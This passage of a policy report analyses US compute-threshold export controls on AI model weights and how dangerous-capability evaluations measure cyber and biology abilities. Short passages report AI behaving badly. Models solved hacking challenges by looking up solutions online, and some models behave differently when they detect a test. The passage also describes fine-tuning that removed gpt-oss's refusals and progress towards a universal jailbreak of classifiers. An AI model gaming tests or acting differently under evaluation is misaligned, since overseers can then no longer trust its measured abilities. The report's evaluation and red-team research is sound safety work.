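Many transfers to allies needed no licence application. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization covered companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries that took specified security measures. They could keep the weights in data centres in other countries, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also exempted these companies' foreign employees from the deemed export requirement, so an American developer could let an Indian engineer in California work with its weights.

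The rule did not restrict API access, so a Brazilian company could still use a model whose weights BIS would normally have barred it from holding.

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some models trained abroad. It used a foreign direct product rule, a type of rule that extends US controls to foreign goods that depend on American technology. This one treated a data centre as a factory and its advanced chips as major components of that factory. A French company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on controlled chips in France would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

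If a cloud company in the United States trained a covered model for the American subsidiary of, say, an Indian company, the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to ask such customers about their plans and to make sure the customers knew about the licence requirement.

### Why BIS counted operations

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of training data and compute. Researchers disagreed about whether to spend compute on more parameters or more data, but generally agreed that more compute improves a model if its architecture stays the same. Developers also set a compute budget before training starts, so they would know early whether a model was likely to need a licence.

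BIS chose the 10^26 threshold partly because of foreign availability. Weights of models below that level were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers had similar models, so BIS thought that controlling them would achieve nothing. BIS also relied on a forecast by government experts, rather than tests of particular models, that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier. It acknowledged that better measures of capability might become available and promised to consider them.

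The threshold is a hundred trillion trillion operations. Performing that many would take 30,000 H100s about 97 days, assuming the chips average 40% of the peak 16-bit speed on NVIDIA's datasheet.

### Counting the operations

BIS explained the count with a network that has a single layer. For each training example, the network first calculates an output, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The total is six operations per parameter per example:

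training operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples, which for a language model are tokens (words and word fragments). The formula is only an estimate for a large model, because the entry required the exporter to count every step of training.

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is just below the threshold of 10^26. Under 4E091, the company could send these weights abroad without a licence. But the entry counted later training, so another 1.7 trillion tokens, about 4% more compute, would bring the model to the threshold.

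Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An extra 1% would leave the example model at 9.7 × 10^25, still outside the entry, even if the company had used that compute to teach the model to write exploits.

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those, because the entry counted operations that the computers actually performed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, divided into groups called experts. It activates 16 of the 896 experts at a time. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, this amounts to about 104 billion parameters for each token. With that figure, training would reach 10^26 operations after about 160 trillion tokens, compared with only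 about 6 trillion if all the parameters were counted. Moonshot has not published the number of tokens, so outsiders cannot tell whether K3's training exceeded 10^26 operations.

BIS also anticipated distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to produce that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train it too.

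For example, a company might use 5 × 10^24 operations to train a small model entirely on answers from its own closed model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model would count as more than 2 × 10^26 operations and need a licence. If the answers made up only 8% of the training data, the company could count just the 5 × 10^24. A competitor that collected the answers through an API would have more trouble applying the rule, because it would need to know how much compute went into another company's closed model.

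### Further training of published models

Published weights are outside the EAR, but a company can download them and train them further without publishing the result. Note 1 to the entry exempted such a model unless the further training exceeded a limit. The limit was the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the Note 2 figure, which was the number of operations needed to match the best published model.

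The table shows three closed models that companies might have built from published ones. All have totals above 10^26.

| Operations in the published model | Further training | Note 2 figure | Limit on further training | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes, unless an exception applies |
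| 1.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | No |

BIS's explanation of the rule gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 operations, but the binding text of the entry set it at 2.5 × 10^25. The binding figure also fits the rest of the entry better, since it is 25% of 10^26. A company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations would have needed a licence under the explanation but not under the entry.

Two law firms used the binding figure but interpreted the 25% differently. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* treats it as a share of "the total training" operations, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* treats it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. ArentFox Schiff's reading is closer to the text, but Note 2 referred to the operations needed with the most efficient published methods, which could be fewer than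 the open model's developer had used.

### A benchmark inside the list entry

Note 2 was meant to stop the control from covering closed models once published models had matched them. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. Officials had to identify the most capable published model "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that were exempt.

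BIS did not name the benchmarks in the entry or explain how to combine them. An exporter could rely on BIS guidance or on any published technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Without either, it could ask BIS to classify the model. A developer could count its own operations, but it needed the government to tell it the threshold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a way to estimate that number. It combines benchmark results into a single capability score, C, and relates the score to training compute, F:

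C = k log F + b

Here k is the rate at which the score rises with compute, and b reflects how good the training methods are. Officials could take C from the best published model and b from the best published methods, then solve for F. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the score, and someone then publishes a method that adds 5 points without using more compute. Developers could now reach the old score with about a third of the compute.

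Officials would have had to ignore that improvement, because Note 2 also said that the figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Exporters could therefore be certain that an exempt model would stay exempt. But the figure could only rise, even as the compute needed for any given ability kept falling.

Note 2 had a more basic problem, because it measured the open model by benchmarks but the closed one only by operations. If the figure were 2 × 10^26 operations, a company with better secret methods could use 1.5 × 10^26 to train a model far more capable than the open one and still be exempt. BIS acknowledged such methods in the same rule, citing closed developers' "proprietary algorithmic advances" as one reason the best closed models were ahead. A less efficient developer, on the other hand, could need a licence for a model weaker than one that anybody could download.

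An average over general benchmarks can also hide the abilities that matter most. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, K3 scored close to the leading closed models of July 2026 on popular benchmarks but far behind them on cyber tasks in a British test. If K3 had set the Note 2 figure, the exemption could have covered closed models that were much better than K3 at breaking into computers. BIS's argument that thieves would ignore such models would then fail, because K3, the free alternative, would not do what they wanted.

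Officials would also have had to update the figure often. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, based on its own aggregate of benchmarks.

### How much ability an operation buys

The agreement among researchers that BIS cited applies to models with the same architecture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* represents this part of its formula with k, which it estimates within families of models that share a training recipe. A fixed threshold does not account for b, which differs between developers and changes over time.

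According to estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would have taken about 1.3 × 10^25 by November 2026, and at the fastest, less than 10^23. The range is too wide to predict when a particular threshold will become obsolete, but even the slowest rate is a serious problem for a rule that officials revise every year or two.

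The developer Moonshot, for example, reports that changes in architecture, data and training methods made its K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2. By that measure, 4 × 10^25 operations with the new methods would achieve as much as 10^26 with the old ones.

Developers also do not always aim for the most capable model their training compute could produce, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent open language models used about 20 times more data per parameter than 2022 research had recommended for getting the most from training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 160 trillion tokens would have the same operation count as the earlier example, 9.6 × 10^25, but it would probably have different abilities and would cost much less to run.

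Low running costs matter because a model can also improve after training, by reasoning at greater length before answering or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Training a model to reason counted towards the 10^26 threshold, but letting the finished model reason for longer did not. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this extra computing at run time as the dominant source of new capability in the most advanced models. Two customers with identical weights could therefore get quite different results, depending on how many chips each could afford.

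*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time compute in any measure of performance. This would better show what a particular system can do, but it would be hard to use in a list entry, because the exporter knows how it trained the weights but not how much compute the buyer will later choose to use on each question. BIS could limit the buyer's chips through an end-use control, as it now does for some data centres. But *Beyond Training* warns that a limit on run-time compute would go out of date in the same way as one on training compute, since developers keep reducing the compute that models need to run.

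Distillation further weakens the relationship between training compute and capability, since a small model can learn from a larger one without repeating all of its training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate because that estimate is meant to measure the relationship in frontier models. BIS's export control had to account for distilled models, and its 10% rule was a reasonable attempt to do so. The rule worked best when a company distilled its own model, because the company had all the necessary records.

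### The case for a compute threshold

These findings are a bigger problem for a threshold meant to identify every dangerous model than for one meant to identify the newest and largest. BIS wanted to control frontier models. It expected leading developers to keep increasing their training compute several-fold each year, so their best models would probably remain above 10^26 even as other developers achieved more with less compute. It accepted that models behind the frontier would spread anyway.

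That defence is weaker for closed models trained with slightly less compute than the threshold. Such a model might be unusually good at one dangerous task and have no open equivalent, in which case controlling its weights could still help. The entry would not have covered it, so to control it BIS would have had to write another entry or send the developer a letter.

Training compute has practical advantages over any test of a finished model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* mentions that training compute is quantifiable and detectable, and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. A run of 10^26 operations occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, which leaves purchase orders, electricity bills and cloud records. A developer that reported only a tenth of its compute would have to explain how it had used the other chips.

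The developer can also do the calculation before it pays for training, so it can choose a secure data centre or plan for a licence application while training is still under way. Engineers who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree on N and D, and the calculation takes almost no effort.

These advantages make compute a good way to choose which models to examine more closely. 4E091 went further and required a licence for models above the compute threshold, whether or not anyone had found a dangerous ability in them. A developer that thought its model was harmless could argue this in a licence application, but the entry provided no exemption on those grounds.

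### From announcement to deletion

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication, but most companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it, so no company ever had to obtain a licence under 4E091.

The entry nevertheless remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that was expected to remove parts of the framework, but it withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

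In May 2026 Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the decision not to enforce, which the department had announced in 2025, was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The department had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion.

BIS formally deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the agency kept some other parts of the 2025 framework, including the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

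The deletion is weak evidence against training compute as a measure. The department had called the policies in the 2025 rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", but that rule also set national quotas for chips, and industry and allied governments had protested its effects. Because nobody enforced the entry, no licence applications or disputed classifications exist to show how well the definition worked.

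### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but does not need permission under the Act to send the weights abroad.

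The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. At the same time, it can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would be almost ten times over this threshold, but its developer could try to rebut the presumption with evidence about the model itself.

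The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include benchmark results, how autonomously the model can act and how many businesses use it. The Commission can therefore designate a small model that has acquired strong abilities through distillation or better training methods. It can also change the threshold as technology improves.

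The European approach corrects some of the errors that come from counting operations, but it leaves developers less certain about which rules apply. Under 4E091, a developer that had counted correctly and stayed below 10^26 operations knew that the entry did not apply. A developer below the European threshold has less assurance, because the Commission may later designate its model for stricter duties on the basis of the model's abilities or reach. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the designation.

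## What a test of a model's dangerous abilities measures

An agency can test the finished model instead of counting training operations. Governments and developers already run such tests, mainly for hacking and biology. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do with a stated amount of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and further training that testers use to bring out its abilities.

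### Four questions about one model

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that use the same underlying model, and within days the US government restricted both. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, but with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Fable 5 made no progress when Anthropic tested it on cyber tasks with the classifiers blocking such requests.

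An official who asks whether this model is dangerous could mean any of four things:

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| What did the developer design the model to do? | The goals and data of its training |
| What can it do under the best elicitation? | The weights, and the best methods anyone has for using them |
| What did it do in a particular test? | The weights, and the tasks, tools and budget that the testers chose |
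| What can a user of the safeguarded product get from it? | The weights, the safeguards, and the user's skill at getting round them |

A developer's intentions are a poor guide to a model's abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview, an earlier model, on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Mythos-class models also beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them to do this.

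A model's ceiling is what it can do under the best elicitation. No test can establish the ceiling for certain, because someone may later find a better elicitation method. If a model solves a task itself, its ceiling is at least that high. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by looking up the solution online, and one case in which OpenAI's o3 did the same. Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently when tested, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

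Anthropic's result for Fable 5 applies to an ordinary user, because the testers did not try to evade the classifiers. In separate trials, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards in general, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the next version in the same way, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model.

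Testers can measure a model's abilities and safeguards separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared a Chinese open model with others, measured the abilities of closed US models with the filters around them switched off, then tested safeguards on the versions available to the public. The models' trained refusals stayed in place in both tests, which could lower a capability score, since a model that refuses a task does not complete it.

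### How a cyber evaluation runs

Testers start with a set of tasks. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. AISI researchers used 71 of these in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must attack in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

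The testers give the model a prompt describing the goal and access to tools, such as a command line on an isolated computer. A program called a scaffold runs the model's commands and returns the results. When the record of the work gets too long for the model to process at once, AISI's scaffold replaces the older parts with a summary that the model writes.

AISI also limited each attempt to 50 million tokens for a capture-the-flag challenge and 100 million for The Last Ones, counting everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning. The model made five separate attempts at each task. It received feedback on whether it had succeeded, but not on partial progress.

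A program usually does the scoring by checking whether the model has found the flag. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It gives partial credit for up to 16 milestones per task, from triggering the flaw to running any code an attacker wants.

Testers need a baseline to compare a model's score with human skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's length by how long an expert would take, and estimates the length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so estimates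 of long horizons are based on very little data.

Even a complete success must be interpreted in light of the test's conditions. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm. It concludes that a model that completes this test can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it initial access.

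### How a biology evaluation runs

Testers cannot safely let a model try to create a pathogen, so they mostly ask it written questions about the knowledge such work would require, and often compare its answers with those of specialists.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, built at OpenAI. Biologists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. For each procedure, they invented mistakes, described the results, and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts answered one question on each of the final 52 procedures, and the researchers set the comparison line at the 80th percentile of these experts' scores.

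A test of a model's dangerous abilities compares how well the model and experts answer questions. But a model meets OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. A model could answer as well as an expert and still be of little use to someone who cannot carry out its instructions. Testers therefore also need studies with human participants.

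### Same weights, different results

A model often stops working on a task with most of its budget unused. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested what happens when it has to continue. They gave the open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro 21 of the ExploitBench tasks and allowed it up to 2,000 responses per run. With the same weights throughout, the model scored 32.4% when a run ended as soon as it stopped, 53.3% when the scaffold asked it to keep working and summarised its earlier work, and 67.0% after the researchers improved how the scaffold handled those summaries.

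The extra turns helped less as runs got longer. On the full benchmark, a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

AISI has found similar effects from larger token budgets. *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most advanced models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. An AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

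But a larger token budget does not help on every benchmark. On five other benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the usual budget, or the top of the usual range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
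| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets were already large. That does not explain why the models hardly improved on HealthBench, where they had over 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

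Feedback can matter as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when they were not. Hackers can usually get this feedback by running an exploit and seeing whether it works. A novice who asks a model about a biology experiment may have to wait days to find out whether the advice was good.

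Running out of tokens also does not prove that a model could have done more with a higher limit. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit barely improved its results, apparently because the model used its tokens unproductively.

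The wording of a prompt can change a score too. CAISI used a prompt from GLM-5.2's developer for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues called gains of this kind "post-training enhancements".

Because of these effects, scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment, but Kang and colleagues report 58.6%. CAISI used all 41 tasks. The higher figure covers only the 21 tasks on which Mythos Preview had achieved full control, and it counts every milestone GPT-5.5 reached in any of three runs. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

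### Further training

Testers who have the weights can also train the model further. Strictly speaking, they are then measuring a different model, because training changes the weights. But an attacker could do the same, so testing only the original could miss the danger.

Wallace and colleagues tried this before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, to solve 264 hacking challenges.

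The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

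The cyber training achieved little. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version scored zero in simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

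These results are for a 2025 model with fairly simple tools, and the researchers say they may not have elicited its full abilities. The results suggest that intensive elicitation cannot always make a weak model dangerous. They also show that low scores can have different causes. The model scored low in biology partly because it refused to use knowledge it had, and in hacking mostly because it lacked the ability to carry out long tasks.

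### Does access to AI help a novice?

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus common in gene therapy.

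The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. They also tended to get further through the procedures. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

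The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence that they gave no help. Only nine people finished the central tasks. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial this small would probably not have shown a statistically significant difference. The models are also more than a year old.

Novices gain much more from AI on written and computer-based tests than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference may be partly because AI's answers are hard to use in a laboratory. In the laboratory trial, participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for another task the models often recommended the wrong materials, which novices could not easily notice.

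*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on over 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. It uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*). The two biology studies illustrate this gap. An agency that based its limit on written tests might control a model that had made little difference in a laboratory.

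### What chance does to a pass or fail line

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A rule covering models that succeed at least half the time would cover this model if the test allowed 100 attempts, but not if it allowed only one.

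An attacker may be able to afford 100 attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 for a run limited to 50 million tokens, so 100 attempts would cost around $1,000. AISI also warns that a larger token budget for each attempt can move a model across a threshold. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million.

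The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent. A model that lacks necessary knowledge will fail for the same reason each time. An average of 2% across 100 different tasks could mean that the model always solves two of them and never solves the rest, in which case repeated attempts would add nothing.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can recognise a success and the failures don't end the attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be feasible for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. For biology questions, they took the most common answer from several copies of the model, but this did not improve the scores.

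A model that fails every trial in a test may still succeed often enough to be dangerous. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of it failing 60 independent trials in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 60 failures therefore rule out success rates above about 5%, but not lower ones. A model with a rate just under 5% would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

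Testers would need 149 failures in a row to show that the success rate is below 2%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. A rule that clears any model with no successes in testing would reward developers for testing less, because a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of passing a test of ten attempts but less than a 5% chance of passing one of 60.

Chance has a large effect on real evaluations because long tests are expensive and testers repeat them only a few times. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI gave Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, and it completed the attack once. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, another ten attempts would have a 35% chance of producing no success. Under a rule based on a single success, whether the same weights are controlled could therefore change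 from one test to the next.

### The case for a fixed protocol

Evaluators still have good reason to give every model the same tasks, tools and budget. The results then show which model is better under those conditions, much as a standard positioning test lets buyers compare machine tools. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what models can do but makes results comparable over time.

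The joint test of Kimi K3 shows how useful it can be to compare models. With a limit of 100 million tokens, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a hacking test, on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. These figures don't show the furthest each model could get, but they support the testers' conclusion that K3 was better at hacking than the best earlier open model and much worse than the leading closed ones.

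Small variations in a model's score can change whether it crosses a legal threshold without changing how it ranks against other models. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment later that month. Both scores are below K3's 32%. But if a rule had set its limit at 23%, GLM-5.2 would have exceeded it only in the second assessment.

The ranking of models can also depend on the budget. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low limit makes progress look slower than it is. For models from the past year, AISI estimates that time horizons grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. With enough turns and a better scaffold, MiMo-V2.6-Pro did better than the more capable GPT-5.5 did with 300 turns. An attacker who can afford only one of these set-ups may care more about this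 result than about how the models compare under identical conditions.

Testers also need to record exactly which weights they used. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview at different times, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's simulated networks. Both versions had the same product name, but anyone who applied the earlier version's result to the newer one would have underestimated its abilities.

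A fixed test eventually becomes too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, so testers could no longer use those tasks to measure how much better a later model was. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field and quotes a Stanford report's warning that tests meant to last for years become too easy within months. Testers can add harder tasks, but then they have to run the older models on them to compare those models with newer ones.

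AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports how the results change. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks. It has not reached that budget on its capture-the-flag challenges, since all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

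## Control by letter and by classified benchmark: the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models because of what they could do, without writing an entry for them on the export control list. It did this through a private letter to Anthropic, using its powers over emerging technologies and over end uses and end users. Earlier that month the President had ordered a classified test of models' hacking abilities and put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which results matter.

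### Controls that do not need a list entry

An end-use control usually depends on what the exporter knows. Suppose a company in Ohio sells ordinary pumps to a trading firm in Dubai. It needs no licence unless it knows, or has reason to know, that the pumps are going to, say, a missile project. If only an intelligence agency knows this, the company can ship the pumps legally.

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for the transactions the letter describes. BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments first, and it can act on intelligence without revealing the source.

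According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. They typically concern particular customers that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, and often come before a broader public rule. For example, the August 2022 letter about NVIDIA's A100 and H100 came about six weeks before BIS published the first version of 3A090. NVIDIA could still sell both chips to customers in most other countries.

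### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an order about AI and cybersecurity. President Trump signed it on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to do two things:

- develop a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model";
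- design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through its standards institute. The order mentions neither BIS nor CAISI, the part of the institute that tests AI models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose them. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, notes that an earlier proposal set the period at 90 days. It adds that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because public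 release usually follows release to partners.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Being covered can also widen access to a model, because the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models for defence where appropriate.

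The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. An article in Just Security argues that the President could not have created one anyway, because the order does not rely on any statute that would support it. However, the clause limits only what that section authorises. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including BIS's power to require export licences.

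### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model.

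The letter required a licence only for foreigners to use the models, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. NVIDIA, by contrast, could comply with its letters by refusing orders from certain countries, because it knew where it was sending its chips.

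According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA.** This is the part of section 1758, the provision on emerging technologies, that allows interim controls.
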